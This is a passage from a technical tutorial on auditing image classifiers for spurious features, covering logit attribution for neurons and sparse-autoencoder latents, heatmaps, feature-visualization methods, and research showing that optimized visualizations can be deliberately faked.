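$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} z_l(x)\,\big(w_k^{\top} d_l\big) + \big(w_k^{\top} b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_k\big) + w_k^{\top}\varepsilon(x).$$

Latent $l$ therefore contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with the class weights. Averaging this contribution over $J_k$ gives an importance score like the one for neurons. In the invented network, a latent whose direction is 0.6 on the plumage neuron and 0.8 on the flower neuron has a dot product of $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 1.7$ with the "hummingbird" weights. At an activation of 2, it adds 3.4 to the "hummingbird" logit. Its dot product with the "bee" weights is 0.52, so it adds only 1.04 to the "bee" logit.

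The last term, $w_k^{\top}\varepsilon(x)$, is the part of the logit that no latent accounts for. Training keeps the error $\varepsilon(x)$ small but doesn't use the class weights, so a small error along $w_k$ can change the logit more than a larger error orthogonal to it. The term is easy to compute for each image. If it is often as large as the gap between the two highest logits, a ranking of the latents omits a contribution that could determine the prediction.

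Some autoencoders also encode activations relative to a baseline other than zero. Sharma first subtracted the average activation over all the training images, so the latents represent differences from an average aircraft image. The constant term absorbs anything common to every class, but features common to one class still appear in the latents.

### When the sum is no longer exact

Many convolutional networks average a grid of activation vectors just before the final layer, a step called global average pooling. Sharma trained the autoencoder before this step, on a 7 by 7 grid, so each latent has 49 activations per image. If pooling is the only step between the autoencoder and the final layer, the formula still holds, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The latent's contribution is then its mean activation over the 49 positions times the same dot product.

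A class score is no longer a simple sum of the latents' contributions when a network applies layer normalization before the final weights, as most vision transformers and Sharma's network, ConvNeXt, do. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A strongly active latent can increase that standard deviation, which shrinks the contributions of all the others. A latent's effect therefore depends on which other latents are active in the same image.

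Dreyer and colleagues faced this problem with CLIP, which scores a class by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the class name. They ask how much the score $y$ would fall if latent $l$ were zero, and approximate the answer from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the latent's activation rises:

$$R_l(x) = y(x) - y(x)\big|_{z_l = 0} \;\approx\; z_l\,\frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial z_l}.$$

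When everything after the latent is linear, the two sides are equal and reduce to the dot-product formula. For CLIP, the gradient adds a correction. When the score is already high, a latent that points the same way as the image's whole vector is assigned a smaller contribution, because increasing it would lengthen the vector without turning it much further towards the class name.

Two tests of the approximation used 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes. One set latents to zero in order of estimated importance, and the other started with every latent at zero and restored them in the same order. Ranking latents by activation times gradient made the score fall faster in the first test and recover faster in the second than ranking them by activation strength alone or by only comparing each latent's direction with the class name.

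A gradient describes the network only near one point, which can mislead when several layers lie between the latent and the output. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. With $F_k$ for everything from the latents to the logit of class $k$, and zero as the baseline,

$$c_l^{(k)}(x) = z_l(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k\big(t\, z(x)\big)}{\partial z_l}\, dt .$$

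These contributions add up exactly to $F_k(z(x)) - F_k(0)$, although the split between latents depends on the baseline. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses this score for both neurons and latents, approximating the integral with 100 steps.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients throughout ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and a highly active channel could lower the winning logit. They also grouped channels that tend to contribute together and, separately, channels that tend to be active together. Fewer channels had to be switched off to destroy the network's recognition of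 a class when they were chosen by contribution rather than by activation. This is good evidence that activation alone is a poor guide to what the network uses.

### Mistaking selectivity for contribution

A feature is class-selective if it activates mostly on images of one class. Selectivity is easy to see in a feature's most activating images, but a class may depend little on a feature that is selective for it. In Sharma's results, three latents each had all of their 50 most activating patches from a single aircraft family (the Boeing 737, the Dash 8 and the Boeing 747). Setting these latents to zero across the whole grid lowered the correct logit by only 0.073, 0.151 and 0.237 respectively, and changed none of the predictions. Another latent, which responds to the cabin windows of airliners, had only 78% of its top patches from the 737. Removing it lowered the correct logit by 0.074, about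 as much as removing the latent that was exclusive to the 737. The drops may be small partly because other latents carry the same evidence, but that is one more reason not to infer a feature's contribution from its selectivity.

Researchers debated this for neurons years earlier. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responded to a finding that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for overall accuracy. It reported that selectivity predicts reasonably well how much accuracy on specific classes drops when the neuron is removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), however, describes another experiment in which the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the neuron was selective for.

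Selectivity works better as a shortcut when there are few classes. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) picks the latent with the highest mean activation for each class of Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Weakening the "church" latent's influence on the final weights reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes mostly unaffected. (Flovik also computes a critical suppression threshold, the edit strength at which a class's logit reaches zero.) On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more of the leading latents were shared between classes and the side effects were larger. An ImageNet audit covers 1,000 classes, and the dot product takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

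### Looking at only one logit

Since the highest logit decides the prediction, a feature influences it only by raising one logit more than another. Between classes $a$ and $b$, neuron $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j(x)\,\big(w_{aj} - w_{bj}\big),$$

and for a latent the corresponding quantity is $z_l(x)\,(w_a - w_b)^{\top} d_l$. In the invented example, the flower neuron ranks second for "hummingbird", with an importance of 1.5. Against "bee", however, its contribution in an average hummingbird image is $1.5 \times (1.0 - 1.4) = -0.6$. Flowers make the network less likely to choose "hummingbird" over "bee".

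Contributions to a single logit are also partly arbitrary. Adding 2 to the flower neuron's weight for every class would raise all logits equally and leave every prediction and probability unchanged. But the neuron's importance for "hummingbird" would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, overtaking plumage as the top feature. Its contribution to the difference between any two logits would stay the same.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) shows the effect in a real ResNet-50. The researchers described the class "beagle" using ten directions in the penultimate layer and measured how much each contributed to the gap between "beagle" and "English foxhound", which the network often confuses. One direction that mattered for "beagle" in general mattered much less for this comparison, because it also raised the foxhound's logit. Another strongly favoured the foxhound. More of the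 ten directions clearly supported "beagle" when it was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with "beagle" less often.

Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two directions ranked highest for the pair changed the gap between the two classes more than removing two at random. The advantage over a single-class ranking was clearest for directions that favour the rival class. Part of that advantage may arise simply because the single-class ranking used a measure that is never negative, so it could not show which directions count against the class.

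Auditing a whole class requires choosing which rival logit to subtract. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a heatmap method, offers several options, including the average of all the other logits and the highest of them. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports taking gradients of the class's probability instead of its logit, which gives more weight to rivals with higher predicted probabilities. The average is a sensible default for finding features such as the bird feeder, which raise one class above nearly all others. It also removes the arbitrariness described above. When two classes share a feature, as fireboats and fountains share jets of water, the auditor should compare those two directly.

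### Averaging away a feature that matters for few images

Averaging over the class gives a low rank to a feature that adds a lot to a few images and nothing to the rest, as with the hummingbird feeder, which the top five neurons missed. Other classes probably have the same problem. Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 classes with a harmful spurious feature, and for 46 of them the search through the top five neurons had reported no spurious features at all. Averaging can't explain all of these misses, because the two searches also used different robust networks and Neuhaus and colleagues examined ten candidates per class.

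Positive and negative contributions can also cancel when averaged. A neuron after a ReLU, or a latent in the linear formula, always contributes to a given logit with the same sign, but a principal component or a gradient-based contribution can be positive for one image and negative for another. Visser and colleagues therefore compute the mean of the absolute contributions as well as the ordinary mean.

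Dreyer and colleagues look for exceptional images instead. For each latent they estimate the mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of its contribution over the class's training images, and flag a new image if

$$\frac{R_l(x) - \mu_l}{\sigma_l} > 3 .$$

They applied this to images that CLIP confidently misclassified and found over 220 failure cases. Some involved spurious visual correlations, while others came from writing in the image or from ambiguous class names such as "crane".

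The threshold works only for rare features. If a feature contributes a fixed amount in a share $p$ of the class's images and nothing in the others, an image that contains it scores $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which exceeds 3 only when $p$ is below 10%. A feeder present in 15% of the images would score only 2.4, so the threshold would miss it. A second list can catch such features by ranking each one by how far its contribution in its top 5% of images exceeds its average over the class. Both the feeder and rarer features that appear in a few percent of the images rank high on this list.

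### Ranking by the model's errors

Before the importance score, the usual way to choose neurons of a robust network started from mistakes. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, introduced this method under the name Barlow. It collects all images with a given label, or all images that the model assigns to a given class, and marks each one as an error ($E=1$) or not ($E=0$). It then computes the mutual information between each feature $F$ and the errors,

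$$I(F;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid F),$$

where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about whether the model errs and $H(E \mid F)$ is what remains of it once the feature's value is known. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest values and trains a decision tree on them, at most three levels deep, to find conditions under which errors are common.

An ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong on 30.9% of images labelled "purse". The error rate rose to 41.8% on images where the activation of a neuron that responds to buckles was below a certain value. These images accounted for 64% of the errors. A buckle can be part of a purse, so the method also finds features of the object itself that the model relies on too much.

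Mutual information cannot exceed $H(E)$. If the model classifies every image of a class correctly, as it does for ostrich, $H(E)$ is zero and every feature scores zero, including any spurious feature that makes the model right. Singla and Feizi abandoned the ranking for this reason. Even at 98% accuracy, a class with 1,300 training images has only 26 errors for ranking 2,048 neurons. Grouping by predicted class would expose the feeder only if the data contained many empty feeders. Barlow is still useful for explaining known errors in a class with many of them, but not for finding out whether an accurate model relies on spurious features.

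### How many features to inspect

Singla and Feizi inspected the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, and crowd workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious. Every rank from 1 to 5 had at least 19 spurious features, and there were more at ranks 4 and 5 than at higher ranks. Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough analysis may need more than five features per class.

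In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes, again examining only the top five neurons for each. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes all five neurons were spurious, so any core features ranked lower. The 643 classes with no spurious neurons in the top five may still have spurious features at lower ranks, which they did not examine.

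The right number of features also depends on whether they are neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents. Yamauchi and colleagues synthesized images that maximize the six features contributing most to a prediction, then checked whether the images preserved the evidence for that prediction. Top-1 accuracy on these images was 92% with neurons and 83% with latents for ResNet-50, but 11% with neurons and 99% with latents for a vision transformer. A short list of neurons can therefore be adequate for a convolutional network but nearly useless for a transformer.

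At the speed of Neuhaus and colleagues, one person could judge 20 features for each of the 1,000 classes in only about 26 hours. An auditor could reasonably start with a sample of about 50 classes and inspect 20 features for each, taking half the features from the ranking by average contribution and half from the list of features that matter for few images. The auditor can then count the spurious features at each rank and, for the remaining classes, stop at the rank where new ones become rare. A single suspect class doesn't provide enough counts to set such a limit, but inspecting all 20 of its features takes only a minute or two.

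## Making a feature visible

A ranking identifies a feature only by its index, such as "neuron 820" for the class "water ouzel", a river bird. To learn what the feature responds to, an auditor can look at real images that activate it strongly, maps of where it is active in each image, and images synthesized to raise its activation. Singla and Feizi showed their annotators all three, because attributes that are hard to tell apart in one kind of visualization can be easier to distinguish in another.

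### The most activating images

The simplest method is to compute the feature's activation on every image in a dataset and look at the few images where it is highest. Singla and Feizi consider only the training images that their network assigns to a given class, and take the five with the highest activation. Neuhaus and colleagues rank the images of a class by how much a principal component contributes to the logit, and take the top five.

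When a sparse autoencoder is trained on image patches, each latent has one activation per patch, so the auditor first has to combine these into a value for the whole image. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained PatchSAE on a CLIP model that divides each image into 14 by 14 patches. They rank images by the latent's average activation over the patches, which favours patterns that fill the picture. A latent with an activation of 10 on a single patch averages only 0.05 over 196 patches, while one with an activation of 0.5 on half of them averages 0.25. An auditor who suspects a small object should also sort the images by the latent's highest activation on any one patch.

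Top images usually have several things in common. If they all come from the class "hummingbird", they all show plumage, a beak and often a blurred green background, whatever the feature responds to. Searching the whole dataset can help. If a feeder feature is also highly active on photographs of bees at feeders, plumage is no longer a candidate. Lim and colleagues measure how widely a latent's top images spread over the classes. With $a_c$ for the latent's summed activation on images labelled $c$, they compute the label entropy

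$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{a_c}{\sum_{c'} a_{c'}} .$$

An entropy of zero means that all the top images have the same label. Lim and colleagues associate low entropy with a distinctive meaning, such as one particular class, and high entropy with something that classes share, such as a style of picture. Many high-entropy latents that were rarely and weakly active had no recognizable meaning. In an audit, low entropy does not show whether a latent responds to the object or to something that appears with it. A plumage latent and a feeder latent could both have only hummingbirds among their top images, and an auditor could not tell them apart from the images alone.

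Images that barely activate a feature provide a useful contrast with those that activate it most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how much they help. They gave a multimodal language model evidence about a feature, or latent, then showed it two new images that were similar overall and asked which one activated the latent more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested 1,000 latents per setting, with five pairs of images for each. For DINOv3 latents on bird photographs, the language model chose correctly in 62.8% of cases from a written description, 66.3% from top-activating images with the active regions marked, and 73.0% when low-activation images were added to those. On ImageNet, the figures were 74.1%, 74.7% and 76.9%.

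Gu and colleagues left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so their test excludes many features that an auditor would call spurious. Contrasting images that have high and low values should still work for those features, and it takes no extra effort. For example, five hummingbird photographs with low values for the feeder component, shown beside its top five images, would mostly show birds without a feeder.

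### Activation maps

A map can narrow the choice when the shared attributes lie in different parts of the image. For a neuron in the penultimate layer of a convolutional network, the map already exists inside the network. Just before global average pooling, neuron $j$ has a grid of activations $A_j$, and the neuron's activation $\phi_j(x)$ is the average over that grid. Singla and Feizi take the grid, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image:

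$$m_j(x) = \mathrm{resize}\!\left(\frac{A_j - \min A_j}{\max A_j - \min A_j}\right).$$

The result works as a soft mask, with values near 1 where the neuron is most active. To make a heatmap for people to look at, Singla and Feizi colour the mask, with red for the highest values, and lay it over the photograph. (The same mask can later control where to add noise.)

In ResNet-50, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map's smooth outline comes from enlarging this grid. Rescaling gives the most active cell a value of 1 in every image, even when the neuron hardly responds, so an auditor also needs to see the activation itself. Neuhaus and colleagues print the component's value and the class probability beside each image.

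In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the photographs contain ground, water and sky, and the map covers only the ground, so we can tell that the feature responds to the ground. We could not tell from the earlier map whether the feature responded to the cougar or the wires. A finer grid might not help much there, because the wires cross the cougar's body.

Singla and Feizi's published core and spurious labels rest mostly on heatmaps. The researchers told their crowd workers to rely on the heatmaps and to consult the synthesized images only when the red region covered more than one object. In the reasons the workers had to give for their answers, "highlighted", the study's label for the heatmaps, appeared more than 1,200 times, while "amplified", its label for the synthesized images, appeared only 29 times.

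No map can separate attributes that occupy the same place, such as the colour and texture of a petal. This is often harmless in an audit, because both attributes usually belong to the same thing and so are either both core or both spurious. It matters when one object overlaps another, and in cases like the red hue in the melanoma study, which may belong to the lesion or to the photograph.

#### Maps for latents and components

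When a sparse autoencoder is trained on image patches, each latent has an activation at every patch, which can be shown as a map over the image. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the latent's activation there, so the parts of the image that the latent doesn't respond to appear dark. In two pictures of hens in different styles, they found one latent that was active on the hen in both. Other latents, such as one for yellow and one for a net, were active in only one of the pictures, on the matching region. An auditor would want to check the net latent further, since a net is not part of a hen.

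Latents trained on a pooled vector or on the class token have no grid of their own. Flovik gives them one with Grad-FAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM, a standard way to make heatmaps for a class, weights each channel of a layer by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds the weighted channels up. Grad-FAM puts the latent's activation $z_l$ in place of the class score. With $F^k$ for channel $k$ of the chosen layer and $P$ for the number of positions in its grid,

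$$\beta_k^{\,l} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^l = \Big|\sum_k \beta_k^{\,l} F^k\Big| .$$

Flovik's encoder is linear. If it reads the pooled activations and the chosen layer is the one just before pooling, the derivative is the encoder weight $W_{lk}$ divided by $P$, and the map becomes

$$L^l_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\Big|\sum_k W_{lk}\,F^k_{ij}\Big| .$$

Each value in the map is exactly the size of that position's contribution to the latent. In a vision transformer, Flovik drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens back into a square. Here the map is only approximate, because attention layers mix the patches before the latent is computed.

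Flovik takes the absolute value where Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, because these latents can be negative as well as positive. But a region that lowers the latent then looks the same as one that raises it. Keeping the sign is better for an autoencoder whose latents are never negative.

Flovik's examples show how a feature's heatmap differs from a class heatmap. In a photograph of a golf ball, the heatmap for the strongest latent covered the whole ball, the second covered its surface texture, and the third and fourth covered parts of the club. Another picture contained a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Grad-CAM marked the church tower, while Grad-FAM also showed a latent active on the golf ball, which the class heatmap did not reveal.

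Neuhaus and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to principal components in the same way, using the component's contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as the score. They label a component spurious only if the other pictures also indicate a spurious feature and the map lies mainly off the object.

### Optimized images

When a map covers two things at once, the auditor can alter an image to raise the feature's activation and see which of them changes. The computer calculates how the activation would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In general form, the result is

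$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \phi_j(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where the penalty $R$ is large for images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Alternatively, one can limit how far the image may move from its starting point.

The feature attack, which Singla and Feizi use, starts from a real image $x$ and adds a change $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \phi_j(x+\delta).$$

The attack takes 25 steps of size 40, with the limit $\rho$ set to 500. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels is at most 388, so this limit has no effect. The number of steps and the starting image determine the result. In the cougar photograph, the attack strengthened the wires.

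Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniformly gray image $g$, with every value at 0.5, and maximize the contribution of a principal component:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30} \alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta).$$

The optimization runs for 200 steps, adapting its step size and returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. A change of length 30, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. The budget is small because feature attacks tend to exaggerate the pattern.

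#### Why the starting point matters

A real image already contains the object and its surroundings, and the attack mainly intensifies some of them, so it is a good way to choose between two candidates in a particular photograph. But the result still looks much like the photograph and still contains the object. Neuhaus and colleagues make this criticism of the feature attacks for "koala", "indigo bunting" and "mountain bike", which resembled the training images and added little to them.

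A gray image contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so anything that appears when it is optimized must come from the feature. Starting from a gray image, Neuhaus and colleagues maximized the "hummingbird" component, and a feeder appeared without a bird. A feature attack on a hummingbird photograph could not give this early sign of a harmful feature, because the bird would still be in the image. The picture for this component also had traces of red flowers. Feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the component may respond to something broader than feeders.

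Flovik starts from random noise instead. For a golf-ball latent, circular shapes appeared first, then the dimpled surface. A random start is about as neutral as a gray one, and repeating it with different noise can show whether the same pattern returns.

#### Why an ordinary network produces noise

Both ImageNet studies optimize images on robust networks. A short calculation shows why. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the pixels. A small change $\delta$ raises the activation by about $g_j^{\top}\delta$. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, the one with the largest effect is

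$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|_2},$$

and it raises the activation by $\epsilon\,\|g_j\|_2$. The change therefore looks like the gradient. In an ordinary network the gradient consists largely of faint, fine-grained patterns that have a strong effect on the network and look like static to a person. Robust training reduces the influence of such patterns, so larger structures, such as the outline of a leaf or a wire, make up more of the gradient.

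Auditors who have only an ordinary network have to suppress the noise by other means. In the optimization for latents, Flovik subtracts two penalties, one on large pixel values and one on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\max_x \; z_l(x) - \lambda_{1}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

Before each step, Flovik also pads the image and randomly shifts, scales and rotates it. Fine noise loses its effect under these changes because it depends on the exact position of each pixel, but a visible pattern keeps its effect.

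Smoothing penalties also remove real detail. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these penalties suppress edges, which would be a problem when visualizing a feature that responds to wires. They also found that the older methods failed on large modern networks, no matter how many random transformations they applied.

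### Fixing the mix of coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Fel, Boissin and colleagues compared the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs with those of images optimized for each class of a vision transformer. They found that the optimized images had far more energy in the fine waves.

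Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude $r$ of every wave to its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\phi_j\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into its waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ puts them back together, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. The optimization cannot fill the image with fine noise, because the strength of the fine waves is fixed. Fixing the strengths discards relatively little that people need, since they recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO also has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to tune. It averages the gradients over all the steps to estimate which parts of the finished picture matter, and makes the other parts transparent.

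MACO works less well when it starts from a real image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compared ways of amplifying the features of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, in photographs. MACO had to keep the photograph's Fourier magnitudes fixed, and its pictures were somewhat noisier and lower in contrast than those from a Fourier method that lets the magnitudes change. The second method is the better choice for an auditor who wants to separate a cougar from wires in a given image.

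Fixing the magnitudes doesn't make a transformer's neurons readable either. Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO for the comparison described earlier, in which a vision transformer recognized its predicted class far more often in images made from latents than in images made from neurons. For a second transformer, trained with DINO, the rates were 89% with latents and 8% with neurons. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, they were 48% with latents and 79% with neurons. So it makes sense to optimize images for latents in transformers, but in convolutional networks an autoencoder may only make the images worse.

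### Sampling from natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking only at extremes. Top images come from a finite dataset, and a handful of them can dominate. An optimized image is a single point with an extreme activation, which may look nothing like the images that normally activate the feature. They propose instead to look for a whole distribution of images $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images while reaching an average activation of at least $m$:

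$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \ge m .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution departs from another, and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation. The solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ grows with the required activation and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, an image whose activation is 2 units higher than another's gains a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in relative probability. To draw images from this distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step, and at each step they nudge the picture towards a higher activation.

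Four people and two AI models rated images made by the new method, MACO, and DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through text prompts. The images visualized 100 features from a convolutional DINOv3 network, and the raters saw them in sets of four without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept, the people gave the new method an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The raters judged clarity, but a clear image can still misrepresent the feature. The new method is also slower than ordinary optimization.

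The formula also creates a difficulty for finding spurious features. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ depends only on the activation, so among images with the same activation, everything else stays as common as it is in natural photographs. Suppose a feature responds only to feeders, and 30% of feeder photographs also show a hummingbird. Then 30% of the sampled images will show one too. The method keeps the co-occurrence that the auditor wants to break up, whereas nothing in the optimization from gray favors adding a bird. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses.

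### Editing one latent and decoding the result

Attributes in the same place need a different approach. Gu and colleagues found pairs of latents with almost identical top images and active regions, where one latent stood for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. To tell them apart, they change a single latent and turn the altered activations back into an image. For patch $p$ with activation vector $h_p$, latent activation $z_{p,l}$ and latent direction $d_l$, the edit is

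$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,l}\,d_l .$$

A factor $\gamma$ of 1 leaves the latent's contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and 2 doubles it. The edit leaves the rest of $h_p$ untouched, so it does not introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Gu and colleagues restrict the edit to the patches that hold at least 80% of the latent's activation. A separately trained decoder generates an image from the edited patches, and the auditor compares versions with less and more of the latent.

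In the test with pairs of bird photographs, adding these edited images to the top-activating and low-activating ones raised accuracy for DINOv3 from 73.0% to 74.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The method also needs a decoder for the network being audited. For most ImageNet audits, low-activating photographs are the better choice, and edited images are worth adding mainly when the classes differ in fine details.

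### When the active patch is not the cause

A map of a patch latent shows where the latent is active, which may not be where its evidence lies, because a vision transformer mixes information between patches. Han and colleagues describe a latent they named "Despair". In one picture its most active patch lay on the floor in the background, but the evidence came from spilled pills elsewhere. The latent became active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. An auditor who trusted the activation map would have named the latent "floor" and probably marked it as spurious for the wrong reason.

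Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation, starts from the latent's activation at one patch and works backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer's layers. At each layer it divides the activation among the inputs that produced it, until every patch of the original image has a score. They tried several rules for this division, including integrated gradients. The most accurate was AttnLRP, which has special rules for attention layers.

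To compare the traced patches with the most active ones, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance, recording how quickly the latent's activation recovered. The traced patches restored the activation better than the most active ones in every layer they tested. Even latents that are active in the right place showed a modest gain.

They also inspected the first 100 latents of each layer in a CLIP model by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the traced ones. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token. The share of mismatched latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of these latents represented abstract or composite ideas, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

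The 14% figure is rough. With 100 latents, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 8% to 22%, and Han and colleagues describe their manual sorting as subjective. They also used Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first latents have to reconstruct the activations largely on their own, so those latents may be broader than the rest. Still, the problem occurs mostly in the late layers, which best represent whole objects and which an auditor would otherwise choose.

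Latents trained on the class token always need tracing. Gu and colleagues trace them to patch latents, which adds information about what the evidence is as well as where. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the class-token latent with respect to patch $p$. Patch latent $i$ receives the score

$$r_i = \sum_{p} \big|\,z_{p,i}\; g_p^{\top} d_i\,\big| ,$$

summed over the patches with the largest gradients. It is high only for patch latents that are both active in the image and able to change the class-token latent. The auditor can then look at the top images of the highest-scoring patch latents, for example to see whether a class-token latent for "freight car" draws on wheels or on graffiti.

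Tracing takes one forward and one backward pass per image, which is little compute for the few dozen latents on an auditor's list. For late layers of a vision transformer, an auditor should compute the traced map for each of the top images and compare it with the activation map. Where the two differ, the auditor should use the traced map to name the latent and to choose which region to disturb.

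## Checking whether the picture is a true account of the feature

Tracing a latent back to its evidence corrects a map that marks the wrong patch. A picture can also mislead because it shows only what activates a feature most strongly, whereas an audit is about how the feature behaves on ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They found two ways to do this to optimized images.

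### Two ways to fake an optimized image

The first is a fooling circuit of six units. Suppose a network has a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. The researchers add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Three further units combine these signals:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C .$$

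The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For an optimized image, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Visualizing $A$ by optimization therefore produces an image of a donut, although $A$ responds only to feathers in photographs.

The classifier's task is easy because the optimization starts from random noise and never produces anything that resembles a photograph. The classifier reached 99.49% accuracy on images not used in training. Geirhos and colleagues built the circuit into every unit in the last layer of the convolutional network Inception-V1. They could make each unit display the picture of a different class, or replace $D$ with a filter that stores any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

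The second method needs no classifier. It exploits the fact that optimized images usually drive a unit far above the activation that any photograph produces. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the researchers added a second term to each unit's output $y$:

$$\bar y = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar\Theta * x + b).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $*$ is convolution, and the filter $\bar\Theta$ mixes the unit's own filter with a strong unrelated pattern. The constant $b$ is so negative that the added term stays at zero for natural images, which is why the researchers call it a silent unit. When the optimization pushes the activation beyond its natural range, the silent unit switches on and its pattern dominates the picture. With this change, all 512 units of one layer gave nearly identical pictures, while ImageNet accuracy stayed the same. Starting the optimization from a photograph instead of noise did not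 prevent this.

Both methods require someone to alter the network. A company might do this to hide a bias from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. An auditor who trained the network has little reason to worry about such tampering. But the two methods show that a unit's optimized image can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, which raises the question of whether ordinary training produces a similar mismatch.

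### The path through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues checked optimized images for the last layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit stands for one class and so has a known meaning. If the optimized image for "cat" contains the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. At every layer they compared the activations for pairs of images by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two images rank the layer's units. Let $r_{\mathrm{vis}}$ be the average correlation between a class's optimized images and its photographs, $r_{\mathrm{same}}$ the average between photographs of the same class, and $r_{\mathrm{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The normalized similarity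 is

$$s = \frac{r_{\mathrm{vis}} - r_{\mathrm{diff}}}{r_{\mathrm{same}} - r_{\mathrm{diff}}} .$$

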